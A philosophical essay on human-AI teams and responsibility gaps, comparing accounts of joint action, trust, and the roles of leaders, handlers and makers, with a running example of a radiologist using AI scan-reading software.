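Two drivers in a convoy are doing something together, while drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they obey the same rules and keep out of each other's way. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque used this contrast in *Teamwork* (1991) to explain joint intention. On their account, the members of a team are jointly committed to a goal if they all want to reach it and all know this about one another. The commitment lasts until they all know that they have reached the goal, that they cannot reach it, or that the reason for it no longer applies. If one member finds this out first, she may stop pursuing the goal, but she takes on the new goal of letting the others know. For example, a lead driver who finds the road closed may give up on the route, but she has to try to tell the other driver.

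Software can do much of this. The radiologist's system could check whether a scan is too blurred to read, and alert her instead of marking it as clear. Schmidt and Loidolt point out in *Interacting with Machines* (2023) that robotics engineers usually go further and follow the philosopher Michael Bratman. He holds, roughly, that people share an intention when each intends to contribute to the same goal and they know this about one another. Engineers can represent these intentions and this knowledge as data. One robot built this way keeps a model of itself and another of its human partner, and plans its actions from an estimate of what the partner wants, knows and can do.

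Schmidt and Loidolt compare Bratman's account of joint action with four more demanding ones. John Searle thinks that people who act together have a special kind of intention, "we intend". Margaret Gilbert thinks that they commit themselves jointly and so form a plural subject. Other philosophers stress ties of feeling and will between the participants, and Thomas Szanto holds that each must directly experience the others as conscious. Schmidt and Loidolt argue that all four accounts require conscious experience, so a machine can take part in joint action only in a thinner sense like Bratman's.

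Cohen and Levesque's definition is closer to Bratman's, because it mentions only goals and beliefs. A machine could satisfy it, if machines can be said to have goals and beliefs, but it would still owe nobody anything. A program that sends no alert when a task has failed is faulty, but it does not wrong the team as a colleague would by noticing the failure and keeping quiet. Schmidt and Loidolt write in one place that collaboration with machines involves no joint commitments, and in another that it requires them. These statements can both be true if "commitment" has two meanings, since a machine can keep to a goal and report on it without being obliged to.

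### Shared mental models and common ground

Teammates also need overlapping knowledge, so Lyons and colleagues count shared mental models among the essentials of a team. Common ground is knowledge that each member has and can assume the others have too. Two doctors may both have read a referral letter, but its contents are not common ground until each knows that the other has read it.

Teammates do not have to share everything. Lyons and colleagues point out that doing so would overload communication and remove the reason for having separate members. In the human teams they describe, the best performers shared their broad goals and left out most of the detail. Engineers therefore try to give a machine some information about what its partner wants. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goal that a person's decisions would best serve. Most versions treat that goal as fixed,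 although Lyons and colleagues describe an algorithm that tracks changing preferences in real time. Stowers and colleagues would add a "theory of mind", meaning a computational model of what each teammate knows, prefers and is likely to do next.

A machine can be very good at a task and still lack this knowledge. OpenAI Five, a group of five neural networks, beat a team of top human players at the video game Dota 2. Stowers and colleagues report that the networks did worse when playing alongside people, and that a later study traced this to their having trained only with other machines. Language models have since made it much easier for people and machines to exchange information, but conversation does not guarantee common ground. The radiologist may assume that her system compared today's scan with last year's when it processed only today's. Groom and Nass identified a real shortcoming here,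 but engineers can reduce it, because keeping track of what a partner knows does not seem to require a sense of self.

### Prediction and direction

Stowers and colleagues take three requirements for coordination from earlier research. Team members must have common ground, be able to predict one another, and be able to redirect one another when plans change (directability).

Machines that learn by trial and error are often hard to predict. Lyons and colleagues describe a program playing Pac-Man that ignored nearby food pellets and moved towards a hostile ghost. In another game, spaceships controlled by learned programs spun as they flew, possibly because the game registered collisions only at the centre of each ship. The spinning made no sense to observers, but a human partner could still work with the ship. Apparently, a teammate needs to be predictable only in the ways others depend on.

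Explanations can help when a plan is surprising. In one experiment that Lyons and colleagues report, a program proposed new routes for a drone, and people complied twice as often when they could see its reasons. Their compliance was also no longer related to how much they trusted the program, because people who can assess a reason have less need for trust. But more compliance is an improvement only if the proposed routes are good.

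Directability takes more than obedience, which designers can build into machines. In a human team, a subordinate may also answer an order with a question or an objection, which is one reason why Klein and colleagues wanted machines to negotiate about goals. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experiments and found no negotiation in any of them, because none deliberately gave the people and the AI opposing views. In a survey that Lyons and colleagues cite, however, most respondents thought that autonomous robots should be able to refuse orders that violate some rules of engagement. A machine could also take over a task that a person is managing badly, but Stowers and colleagues warn that this threatens the person's agency.

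### Trust

Trusting someone means accepting that she could let you down while expecting that she will not. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood 2026) builds on studies by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who sorted the words people use about trust into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two concern performance and the last two concern character. These qualities can conflict. A weapon may reliably find and hit enemy vehicles even when civilians are beside them, and a weapon that strikes less reliably may be more ethical if it holds fire to spare civilians. The qualities people need from a machine also depend on their purpose. A peacekeeping force might distrust a highly lethal drone that an army at war would trust.

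Wood thinks that testing can show even an opaque system to be capable and reliable. He would also, somewhat awkwardly, call it ethical if it always holds back when a target is unclear. But he doubts that a machine could be sincere. Schmidt and Loidolt are stricter and would speak only of a machine's reliability, which is measurable. In their view, trust is directed at another being's intentions and good will, so a hammer cannot betray someone as a friend can.

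Designers can nevertheless produce the attitude without anything to justify it. In research that Lyons and colleagues describe, people rated a robot as more benevolent when its stated intentions included sacrificing itself for others. Lyons and colleagues also mention an older argument that automation has no intentions, so anyone who calls it benevolent is describing its designer. This seems right for the radiologist's software. She can measure how often its marks are correct, but if she also counts on it to put patients first, she is trusting the people who built it and chose its thresholds.

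### Role and rank

A role is a set of tasks and duties, and rank determines who directs whom. Hughes and Habli classified the 54 experiments using a scheme that psychologists had developed for human teams. They looked at how much team members depended on one another, whether they could swap roles, who led, and how information flowed. Five types of team accounted for 42 of the experiments. They use "equanimity" for teams in which everyone does the same job.

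| Type of team | Experiments | Division of work | Leadership | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One AI system helps one person | One member leads | The AI system suggests a label for a picture and the person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members do different jobs | Shared | An AI navigator works with a human pilot and a human photographer |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI system need each other to finish | One member leads | Each partner controls different steps in a cooking game |
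| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI system do the same job | Shared | Both try to score goals in a video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job | Shared | Several people and an AI system agree on quiz answers |

Across all the experiments, people managed others in 20 and advised in 4, while AI systems managed in 2 and advised in 32. Hughes and Habli coded 29 experiments as having a single leader throughout and 22 as having members who shared the lead.

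The radiologist and her software match the AI assistant type. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say why the machine in such a team is more than a tool, since the person could do the whole task alone and makes every final decision. They also note that the usual definition of a human-AI team requires unique and complementary abilities, which seems to exclude teams whose members all do the same job. Applied strictly, the definition might exclude 25 of the 54 experiments, or 46 per cent. This is a problem for the team model, because most of the classified experiments with a single leader are of the AI assistant type, in which the human clearly leads but the machine may not count as a team member.

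These figures describe what researchers have chosen to study, often with video games, not how hospitals or armies work. One researcher did all the coding, and the search found only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. Even so, the results partly support Groom and Nass. Kargarnovin and colleagues urge people to see AI as a genuine teammate rather than a tool, but researchers who use the word "team" have mostly built AI advisers.

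### Degrees of partnership

Schmidt and Loidolt think a machine can be a partner in some senses but not others. They begin with a broad notion of agency, which covers anything that takes over some control of a situation by processing information. An electric toy car steered by a program qualifies, but a wind-up toy does not. They then ask whether the person and the machine share a goal, and whether people anticipated everything the machine might do.

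In what they call coordination, person and machine have different goals but each takes account of the other, as when a virus scanner pauses because the user needs the computer's memory. This is partnership only in a trivial sense. Collaboration is a weak form of partnership in which person and machine pursue a goal that people have set, and the machine behaves only in ways that people have planned. Cooperation is also a weak form of partnership, but the machine goes beyond what anyone anticipated. The radiologist's system probably belongs in this last group, because it learned from examples which features of a scan to look for.

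To illustrate cooperation, Schmidt and Loidolt imagine a solar-powered rover on an unknown planet. It takes a winding route through the shade, which makes no sense to the scientists on Earth. When they try to steer it into the sun, it warns them that the sunny route is worse, and they let it continue through the shade. Months later, they discover energy fields that would have made the sunny route less efficient. The rover contributed to the discovery, but Schmidt and Loidolt call its contribution "blind" because only the scientists could understand what it meant.

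Schmidt and Loidolt argue that strong partnership, which they call social partnership, is possible only with a being that one can treat as an end in itself. They take this idea from Kant, and it means that partners may use each other for their own purposes, but not only for those purposes. Schmidt and Loidolt conclude that such a partner must be conscious, and that the words "team" and "teammate" properly apply only at this level. A machine must really be the kind of thing that can be a partner, whether or not a person feels that it is her partner. They are less clear about how human a partner has to be. They reject Kant's full notion of autonomy as too demanding, since people can partner with children and working animals, but later they reserve strict partnership for human-like agents.

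For responsibility, the step from collaboration to cooperation matters more than who counts as a full partner. A machine takes that step by doing things that nobody anticipated, and Matthias thought that such behavior deprives makers and users of control. The rover's story makes cooperation look safer than it is because it ends well. If the rover had driven into a crevasse, the scientists would have had to explain why they deferred to a machine whose route made no sense to them.

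### Tool or sidekick

Calling a machine a tool makes it clear that the person is in charge. It also fits Schmidt and Loidolt's view that even highly autonomous machines serve only human purposes. But people expect a tool to behave the same way every time. Wood considers it risky, and perhaps negligent, to treat an opaque and unpredictable system like a hammer.

In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) find the choice between tool and teammate of little use to system builders and propose the sidekick from popular fiction as a model instead. Like Batman's butler Alfred, a good sidekick learns the hero's preferences, anticipates his needs and stays out of the way. Their prototype for army intelligence analysts, also named ALFRED, searches hundreds of thousands of documents in the background and picks out what the analyst is likely to need. They drew six design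 principles from more than a dozen projects. A sidekick should take over work that needs no human thought, fit into the user's way of working, make its limits clear, learn from feedback, be simple rather than clever, and adapt what it shows to each user. The user stays in control and can switch off the automated help.

Bruni and colleagues do not discuss responsibility. A sidekick's strengths can also make errors harder to notice. An analyst who never sees a document because ALFRED ranked it low does not know there was anything to overrule. Bruni and colleagues mention complacency and errors of omission as risks, and they ask for transparency, but they also want a system that its user rarely has to think about. When they wrote, they had not yet compared the sidekick with rival approaches, so the case for it rests on their experience as designers. They also had a commercial interest, since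 two of the three worked for Aptima, which holds the trademark "Sidekick".

### Humans as handlers

Wood prefers to compare people who work with opaque AI to dog handlers, an analogy he develops for military systems. A combat dog is rigorously trained and closely tied to its handler, but it can still act against the handler's wishes. Wood rejects two other analogies common in that field. Comparing an autonomous weapon to a child soldier brings in the wrongs of using children in war and assumes more unpredictability than a lawful weapon may have. The centaur, which represents very close coupling between person and machine, has been useful in his view, but it makes the machine an extension of the person. That is a poor fit because the people in charge of such a weapon often manage it without controlling it from moment to moment, and the deepest worries about these weapons concern outcomes that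 nobody intended.

A dog's behaviour, like an AI system's, depends on both its physical make-up and its training. Two Labradors can obey the same order differently. One trained for hunting bolts after whatever it has to fetch, while one trained to assist a blind person goes carefully and keeps that person safe. Handlers have to know which kind of dog they have, and Wood thinks they learn this mainly through familiarity. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Similarly, tank commanders can sense that something is wrong with a vehicle before they can say what.

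Familiarity matters to Wood because it does not require transparency. People trust one another without seeing into each other's minds, so he sees no reason why trusting a machine should require understanding its inner workings. He is cautious about software that explains an AI system's outputs, because a wrong explanation may damage trust more than no explanation would, and a plausible one may lead a handler to ignore a sound hunch. But he accepts that explanations can help someone who already knows the system well, and that some technical knowledge improves a handler's predictions.

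A handler in Wood's sense therefore needs much more preparation than an ordinary user. He takes part in the system's training to learn what data it uses, what mistakes it makes and how further training corrects them. He also tries to trick or break it. Wood compares buying a finished AI system to buying a trained dog, which will not fully obey a stranger. In the field, the handler judges whether the situation resembles ones where the system has made mistakes before. It is his job to halt a strike that would put too many civilians at risk, even if an officer has ordered the mission. Afterwards, he helps the technicians find the cause of any error and has a say in how they retrain the system.

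Wood also discusses where the comparison fails. A dog's mistake is usually confined to that dog, whereas a fault in networked weapons can spread to many at once. Fear may confuse a dog, but a machine is more likely to fail because of bad data or a programming error, and one failure may reveal a defect in the whole system. Soldiers can also become too attached to robots. One was in tears when he brought a bomb-disposal robot in for repair, and another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. Armies use such robots partly to keep soldiers out of danger, so this kind of bond defeats that purpose. Wood suggests pairing a handler with a program that can run on different vehicles, so that the handler can lose a vehicle without losing a partner.

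Wood wants handlers to treat the system as a collaborator whether or not it is an agent, because this keeps them alert to what it might do on its own. Schmidt and Loidolt insist that a partner must really be an agent, but the two positions are compatible because Wood recommends an attitude for its practical effects and leaves the handler in charge. A bigger problem is the lack of evidence. Wood calls his proposal a sketch and does not test whether people develop reliable hunches about opaque AI. Handlers can often see that a dog is frightened or excited, but an AI's wrong "clear" mark looks just like a correct one. Hunches also improve only with feedback, and the radiologist may learn about a missed tumour a year later or not at all.

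Wood holds the handler responsible for what the system does, just as a dog handler is responsible for his dog's mistakes. This is persuasive when the handler has been through the preparation Wood describes, which gives him much of the knowledge and control that blame requires. But the radiologist did not help train her system, which the hospital bought ready-made and the maker changes every month. She is therefore not a handler by Wood's own standard, and if the hospital calls her one, it gives her the blame without the preparation that would justify it.

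### Who can answer for a role

Lyons and colleagues write that interdependence implies shared responsibility for getting a task done, and one of their examples is a person and a robot pushing a box together. Each is responsible for part of the work in this sense, but the robot cannot answer for pushing badly. Members of a human team can also share blame, because colleagues can ask each member to explain her part and can blame her if she did it badly.

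Suppose the hospital used to have two radiologists read every scan and has replaced the second with the AI system. The system has taken over her task but not her duty to answer for how it is done. It may find more tumours than she did, but when it misses one, the hospital cannot ask it to account for the mistake, as it could have asked her. Nor could the system have complained beforehand that the workload was becoming dangerous.

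If the hospital expects the remaining radiologist to supervise the system as well as read the scans, she can fairly be held responsible for that second job only if she has the time and information to do it. The hospital chose to fill a radiologist's role with a system that cannot answer for its mistakes, so it has to decide in advance who will explain a missed tumour to the patient.

Other duties of a teammate also pass to people outside the team. A second reader who realised she had never learned to read images from a new type of scanner would have to tell her colleague. With a machine, the maker has to build in a warning for such images, and the hospital has to check that it works. If the maker neglected to build in the warning and the system marks such a scan as clear, the maker is at fault in much the same way as a colleague who kept quiet.

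Rank also works differently when the subordinate is a machine. A person who carries out an order she knows is wrong shares the blame, and she may save her leader from a mistake by refusing. A machine that does the same takes none of the blame, and it will not prompt the leader to reconsider unless its designers gave it some way to object. A leader of machines may therefore have to answer for more than a leader of people, with fewer colleagues who could have stopped her.

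## The case for a machine team member under a human leader

In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California. Nobody was hurt, and Google admitted some responsibility. Three months later, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the car died. Tesla expressed sympathy but insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, uses the two crashes to ask who should answer for a machine that performs most of a task itself. He thinks a human leader should, although the leader may be the person in the car in one case and the company in another.

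### Sparrow's gap and the retribution gap

Nyholm was replying to philosophers who think that nobody may be responsible in such cases. One of them, Robert Sparrow, wrote about autonomous weapons in 2007. In Nyholm's summary, Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, because they cannot fully control or predict what the weapon will do, or the commanding officer, whose orders do not fully determine its actions. Sparrow thinks the weapon acts for reasons of its own, but that punishing it would make no sense because it cannot suffer. He concludes that there is nobody left to hold responsible. Matthias had traced the gap to machines that learn, whereas Sparrow's argument depends on the weapon making its own decisions.

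Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whom Nyholm also discusses, reached a milder conclusion about cars. They argue that blaming manufacturers might discourage them from developing a technology with large potential benefits. Blaming users for failing to step in would be unfair, since crashes will be so rare that nobody can stay alert for them. Singling out the users whose cars crash would also be unfair, because they imposed the same risk as every other user and were just unlucky. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would therefore have all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

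A tax can compensate victims, but it does not identify anyone to blame. John Danaher calls this problem a retribution gap. When a robot harms someone, people want to punish an individual, but the robot is not a suitable target, and there may be no suitable human either. De Jong (2019) observes in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that deciding who will pay is easier than deciding who deserves blame. One can accept that people want to punish someone without thinking this desire is justified.

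Nyholm begins his reply with the example of someone who uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that she can neither predict nor control it. Nobody would call the device an agent, and if it injures a bystander, she is responsible because she chose to use it. So unpredictability is not enough to create a responsibility gap. The machine would also have to act independently of people in some fairly strong sense, and Nyholm argues that present machines do not.

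### Nyholm's argument

Nyholm distinguishes levels of agency by what an agent can do, often only within a limited domain such as traffic. Basic agency means pursuing a goal using representations of one's surroundings. His example, from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that moves round a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. Principled agency adds rules about how to pursue the goal, as when a player tries to score without breaking the rules of the game. Supervised agency adds an authority, such as a referee, who watches and can step in. At the highest level, a responsible agent can understand criticism of what it does and either change course or defend itself with reasons that others could accept.

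Nyholm then argues as follows:

1. An automated car has basic and principled agency. It steers towards a destination with the help of its sensors and an internal model of the road, and it keeps to the traffic rules.
2. Its agency is supervised, because the person in the car can take over or because engineers monitor the car and update it.
3. It is not a responsible agent, since it cannot discuss the reasons for what it did. A small child is at the same level as the car, though over a much wider range of activities.
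4. Supervised agency can be individual or collaborative, depending on who starts the activity. A child who plays with its toys while its parents watch is acting on its own. A child who rakes leaves because a parent asked it to, and under the parent's eye, is doing something together with the parent, even if the child does most of the raking.
5. A car does not choose its main goals. The traveller decides to go to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car must drive. Its agency is therefore collaborative, like the child's when it rakes leaves.
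6. In some collaborations only one party is a responsible agent. Suppose an adult takes a child along to rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult watches and would give orders if necessary. The adult is the one responsible for the robbery, because he initiates, supervises and manages it.
7. In the same way, the people who initiate, supervise and manage what a machine does are responsible for it.

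Much of Nyholm's argument depends on the bank robbery, which differs from a car crash in important ways. The adult intends the robbery and also wrongs the child by involving them in it, whereas a traveller does not intend a crash. A closer comparison would be a child who scratches a neighbour's car while raking leaves. The parent is the obvious person to ask about the scratch, but how much blame she deserves depends on whether she was watching and whether she could have expected it. We can use Nyholm's argument to decide whose conduct to examine, but not to judge how bad that conduct was.

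The leader may be someone other than the person nearest to the machine. If the person in the car is supervising it and would take over when necessary, Nyholm holds her responsible. Tesla took the same position about a customer who had died, but it asserted that the customer was supervising, whereas Nyholm stipulates it as part of his example. If engineers monitor the car and keep updating it until it drives as they think it should, he holds them mainly responsible. With a military robot, the likely candidates are the officers who set its goals and the designers who adjust it to suit them. Nyholm would accept that there was a responsibility gap if a robot appeared on the battlefield without anyone putting it there. Since people do put it there, he thinks the question is which of them is most responsible.

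He suggests five questions for finding that person. Who supervises and controls the machine? Who can start it, take over from it or stop it? Whose preferences does its behaviour conform to? Who is best placed to observe what it does? And who understands, at least broadly, how it works? Ownership and professional roles also matter, because people can have responsibilities for things they do not directly control.

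The account applies only to machines that people can control, at least indirectly, and can update or switch off. Nyholm admits that if people lost all control of a machine, it would no longer be collaborating with them and a genuine responsibility gap could appear. He thinks such cases need a separate theory. He also calls it imperative to design cars and weapons that people can control and update or at least stop. His claim that humans lead these machines is therefore partly a description of existing machines and partly a requirement for the people who build them.

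### Reasons to prefer a team to a symbiosis

Nyholm argues against the idea of an independent machine but does not discuss symbiosis, so the case for preferring the team model to symbiosis has to draw on points that he and others made for different purposes.

A team keeps its members' contributions separate. Nyholm implies this when he says that the traveller sets the end of a journey and the car company determines the means. One can then ask the traveller about the destination and the company about the driving. But under symbiosis, even Licklider expected that it would sometimes be hard to say who had contributed what. Teams can also have this problem when they reallocate tasks between a human leader and a machine, as the teams Gillespie describes in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* do to achieve their aim. Their contributions stay separable only if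 someone records who had which task when things went wrong.

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that people and devices produce responsible action jointly, which they call co-agency. They deny that one can assign responsibility to separate actors at all. They discuss Noah, a boy who learned to wash his hands carefully during the pandemic and developed a compulsion. His family is considering joining a study of a wristband that measures signs of stress and alerts him when his stress rises, so that he can use what he learned in therapy before the urge takes over. His therapists depend on his parents, on technicians, and on sensor data whose processing they barely understand.

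The dependence is real, but Kropp and Renner's own story contains several separate decisions. Somebody designed the wristband and somebody else offered it to the family. Noah's mother supports taking part, while his father worries about relying on a device that nobody has fully validated. If the wristband failed because of a bad sensor, we could reasonably ask the designers about the sensor and the researchers about their checks. Kropp and Renner also remark that people in a poorly coordinated network know too little about one another, which fragments their responsibilities further. That seems a good reason to settle each person's duties in advance.

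Another advantage of the team model is that a leader can overrule the machine or remove it. Nyholm comes close to this argument when he insists on machines that people can stop, but he only implies the contrast with symbiosis. A hospital can withdraw a system from a team and still have capable radiologists. If the system has become part of how a radiologist thinks, withdrawing it takes away some of her ability, at least for a while. A team whose members have let their skills decay would lose ability too, so the advantage depends on how the hospital uses the machine as well as on whether it calls the machine a team member.

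People also have long experience of delegating work. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, points out that norms already exist for people who train, sell and use working animals. Wood likewise claims that thinking of people as handlers makes responsibility clear and traceable. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recommends that organisations put on record one person, rather than a committee, to answer for each AI system's results and mistakes. None of these sources presents this as an argument against symbiosis, but it is one, because symbiosis has fewer precedents to draw on. The nearest is the way people excuse one another for lapses of memory or self-control, which gives little guidance about what a software company owes its customers.

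The last argument is that a machine may be unable to benefit from a symbiosis, as Licklider's fig tree and wasp both do. Köhler remarks that current AI systems probably have no morally relevant interests. He says this only to explain why a case with a child is morally messier than one with a machine, so the argument against symbiosis is again only implied. If a machine has no interests, nothing can benefit it, and talk of mutual benefit may distract from whoever does gain. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson suggest that this might be employers, who they expect will own most people's AI "co-workers". The argument also counts against the word "teammate", since human teammates have interests. But it supports the part of the team model that puts a person in charge, because a leader who overrules or switches off a machine without interests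 does it no wrong.

A defender of symbiosis can correctly reply that Licklider's humans already set the goals and judge the results, so the same person initiates, supervises and manages in his scheme as in Nyholm's. Human leadership is therefore an argument only against the stricter kind of symbiosis, in which neither partner ranks above the other.

The defender can add that close coupling better describes what people do. A leader is supposed to receive a subordinate's work and then judge it, but the mark has already steered the radiologist's attention by the time she judges a scan. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, shows that one can accept this kind of coupling and still insist on a responsible person. He compares a good AI system to a prosthesis that extends a carer's attention, and requires that each decision have a recognisable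 human who can explain it, apologise and repair the harm.

This reply is persuasive as psychology. But the team model has the advantage of giving people duties before anything goes wrong, and it can do so even if symbiosis describes their thinking more accurately. A hospital could accept everything the defender says about the radiologist's attention and still make her the leader. It would then have to protect her ability to judge the machine, or she would have a leader's duties without being able to carry them out. For example, it could have her read some scans before she sees the machine's marks.

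### Whether it is collaboration

Köhler agrees with Nyholm that cars have supervised agency and that humans are responsible in Nyholm's examples, but he denies that the humans and the cars are collaborating. Doing something together requires a shared intention. Even on Bratman's theory, which is the most open to machines, the traveller and the car would each have to intend that *they* drive home. But the journey goes just as well if the car simply aims for the address and the traveller intends to use the car to get there.

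Appealing to the human's authority over the machine does not help Nyholm either. Köhler considers the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's theory to hierarchies, in which the subordinate adopts the leader's orders as part of a plan. The extension still begins with a shared intention, so authority cannot replace one. Nyholm could answer that he meant "together" in a looser sense. In his example, the parent may want a tidy lawn while the child only wants to please, and people would still say they were doing the garden together. But "together" explains less about responsibility the more loosely it is used.

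Köhler thinks a more familiar relation, people's use of the machine as an instrument, explains who is responsible. Someone who trains and sells a police dog must train it well enough for the job, make sure its user can control it, and tell the user about the risks. The user must know those risks, keep the dog away from innocent bystanders, and avoid treating it in ways that make it more dangerous. If the dog bites someone, whoever neglected these duties is responsible. Köhler holds that similar duties apply to the designers and users of AI systems, and that it makes no difference that the instrument is an agent. He sees no moral difference between using a dog and using an unpredictable machine if each has a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander.

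He even thinks the duties should be stricter for AI, because designers and users have more control over a machine than over an animal and can assess its risks better. This is doubtful for a system like the radiologist's, which is retrained every month. People have worked with dogs for a very long time, and a dog's training doesn't change that often.

Köhler does not think that unpredictable machines create a responsibility gap. Sometimes nobody can predict at all what a program will do. This is harmless in a chess engine, but using an armed robot that unpredictable would be reckless, and whoever did so would be responsible. When a system is reliable but nobody can rule out a bad result, its users may be responsible if the risk was too high or they took too little care. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, Köhler regards the harm as an accident for which nobody ought to be responsible,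 so there is no gap.

Recklessness is harder to distinguish from accident in medicine than with armed robots. A hospital may be unsure how often a newly updated system misses tumours and still have good evidence that its radiologists would miss more without it. Using such a system is not reckless, but the hospital would have a duty to measure the risk while using it and stop if the results are bad.

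Evans, Robbins and Bryson object to the word "collaboration" because they think it implies that the parties have similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action or moral responsibility. They argue that a machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues its ends, but at least one human always chooses those ends. This human's interests may differ from those of the people who work with the machine, and they describe AI in the workplace as mainly an extension of capital rather than labour. Sarkar (2023) argues that calling AI a collaborator takes credit from the people whose labour lies behind it and hides an often exploitative relationship between its producers and its users. He prefers to call it a tool or instrument.

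In Nyholm's main example, the traveller both sets the car's goal and rides in it. At work, however, the person who supervises a machine often did not choose its purpose. A leader whose subordinate serves someone else's ends is in a weak position, even if she is formally in charge. In that case, the person whose ends the machine serves must share responsibility for it.

Nyholm's conclusion does not depend on the words "team" or "collaboration". Köhler points out that Nyholm's five questions are the same ones people would ask about any instrument that had caused harm. Dropping the words also improves the account in one respect. Nyholm allows for a responsibility gap wherever people lose control of a machine, because they are then no longer collaborating with it. But loss of control should excuse people only if they could not reasonably have expected it. Someone who releases a dangerous dog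 that she cannot call back is responsible for releasing it. A company that puts a machine into use with no way to stop it is in much the same position, as is the person with the randomising device in Nyholm's example.

### When the humans are not on one team

De Jong agrees that automated cars do not act independently of people, but she objects that the answer to each of Nyholm's questions can be a different person. One person may be able to stop the car, another may be able to update it, a third may be best placed to watch it, and the car may drive according to the preferences of a fourth. Nyholm discusses a simpler case of this kind, in which someone buys a car that its maker continues to monitor and update. He says it is very difficult to determine who is most responsible, and he does not try to settle the question.

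In de Jong's view, the owner and the company each collaborate with the car but not with each other. Each has its own goals, so what is best for one may not be best for the other. Suppose the car crashes on the way to the grocery store only because of where it happened to be at that moment. It is unclear whether to blame the person who chose the store or the person who wrote the navigation software. If several firms wrote the software, with no clear hierarchy among them, tracing who did what is even harder.

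One response is to make a single party, such as the manufacturer, answer for everything, as a commander answers for his troops. De Jong discusses Danaher's worry that this could blame the manufacturer more than it deserves. Dividing the blame according to each person's contribution avoids that problem, but the shares together may not match the harm.

Individual shares of blame probably don't have to add up to the severity of the harm. Several people can each make a small mistake and together cause a death, as seems to have happened with the Therac-25. The death is no less terrible for that, but each person should be blamed only in proportion to what they did. If the victim's family still wants someone to suffer in proportion to the loss, there is what Danaher calls a retribution gap, but it would be wrong to fill it by exaggerating someone's guilt.

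Tracing the contributions is the more serious problem, though investigators can sometimes manage it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Parks, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her six seconds before the impact and then classified her as several different things. It was designed to suppress emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver was not paying enough attention. The board also criticised Uber's safety culture. Nyholm's questions have different answers here, since the driver could have stopped the car, but the car was following Uber's preferences about when to brake. Both the driver and Uber therefore bear some responsibility.

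All these people worked for or with one company, which made the inquiry easier. De Jong's worry applies best to machines whose makers, owners and users have no organisation in common. Appointing a single owner for each system, as RAND advises, would at least let an injured person know whom to ask for an explanation. But that owner might not deserve the blame, and would be an easy scapegoat if they lacked the power to change or withdraw the system.

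### Systems that only advise

Nyholm's argument is about machines that act while a person watches. Several of its steps don't fit the radiologist's case, where the system only marks the scan and she writes the report, even though the argument might seem easier to make when the human acts herself.

The system may not be an agent. Köhler uses Christian List and Philip Pettit's conditions, under which an agent represents how things are, has states that specify how they should be, and intervenes when the two don't match. He thinks AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, meets these conditions because it tracks the board and makes moves that tend to win. Software that sorts scans certainly represents something, but it is less clear that it tries to bring anything about. Köhler notes that many learning programs are probably not agents. If the scan-sorting software is not one, Nyholm's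 argument fails at the first step. Köhler's argument is unaffected, because he holds that an instrument need not be an agent. Advisory systems are therefore a reason to prefer the instrument view.

Supervising an adviser also differs from supervising a car. Someone watching a car can see it drift out of its lane, but someone checking a mark on a scan has to read the scan herself to find out whether the mark is wrong, so taking over means doing the whole task.

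A machine adviser can also gain more authority than its title implies. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's output, even though the machine doesn't hold authority as a person does. Responsibility stays with the people and organisations that set up, run and oversee the arrangement. For example, if the hospital requires a written justification only when a radiologist overrules the system, the system still only advises, but the rule makes agreeing with it easier. In Nyholm's terms, the hospital is then managing the pair, and it should answer for the effect of its rule.

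Nyholm later took a different position on medical AI. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) argue that opaque systems do produce responsibility gaps. The change is smaller than it looks, because one of his five questions is who understands the machine, and with an opaque system possibly nobody does. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* likewise argues that opacity can prevent people from taking responsibility for what a system does.

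Lang and colleagues want the main parties to fill such gaps by accepting responsibility together. They take the idea from Danaher, who calls it "responsibilisation", and *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes their version as shared answerability. For example, a hospital and a system's maker might agree, before the hospital uses the system, that both will explain its failures and deal with the consequences. Such an agreement would give patients someone to turn to. But a party can take on a duty to answer for a mistake without being to blame for it, so the agreement would fill a gap in accountability without filling any gap in blame.

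### The radiologist, the hospital and the maker

Nyholm's questions do not identify a single person as responsible for the missed tumour. The answers below follow from the case and a few plausible assumptions about how hospitals and makers work.

| Question | Radiologist | Hospital | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the system? | She checks its mark on each scan | It decides how staff use the system | It monitors performance and issues updates |
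| Who can stop it? | She can reject a mark | It can switch the system off | It can withdraw an update |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | Her past readings have shaped it | It may have asked for certain settings | It chose the threshold for a suspicious scan |
| Who can observe it? | She sees one case at a time | It could compare marks with later diagnoses | It could compare results across hospitals |
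| Who understands it? | She knows some of its usual mistakes | It knows what the maker has disclosed | It knows how the system was built and tested |

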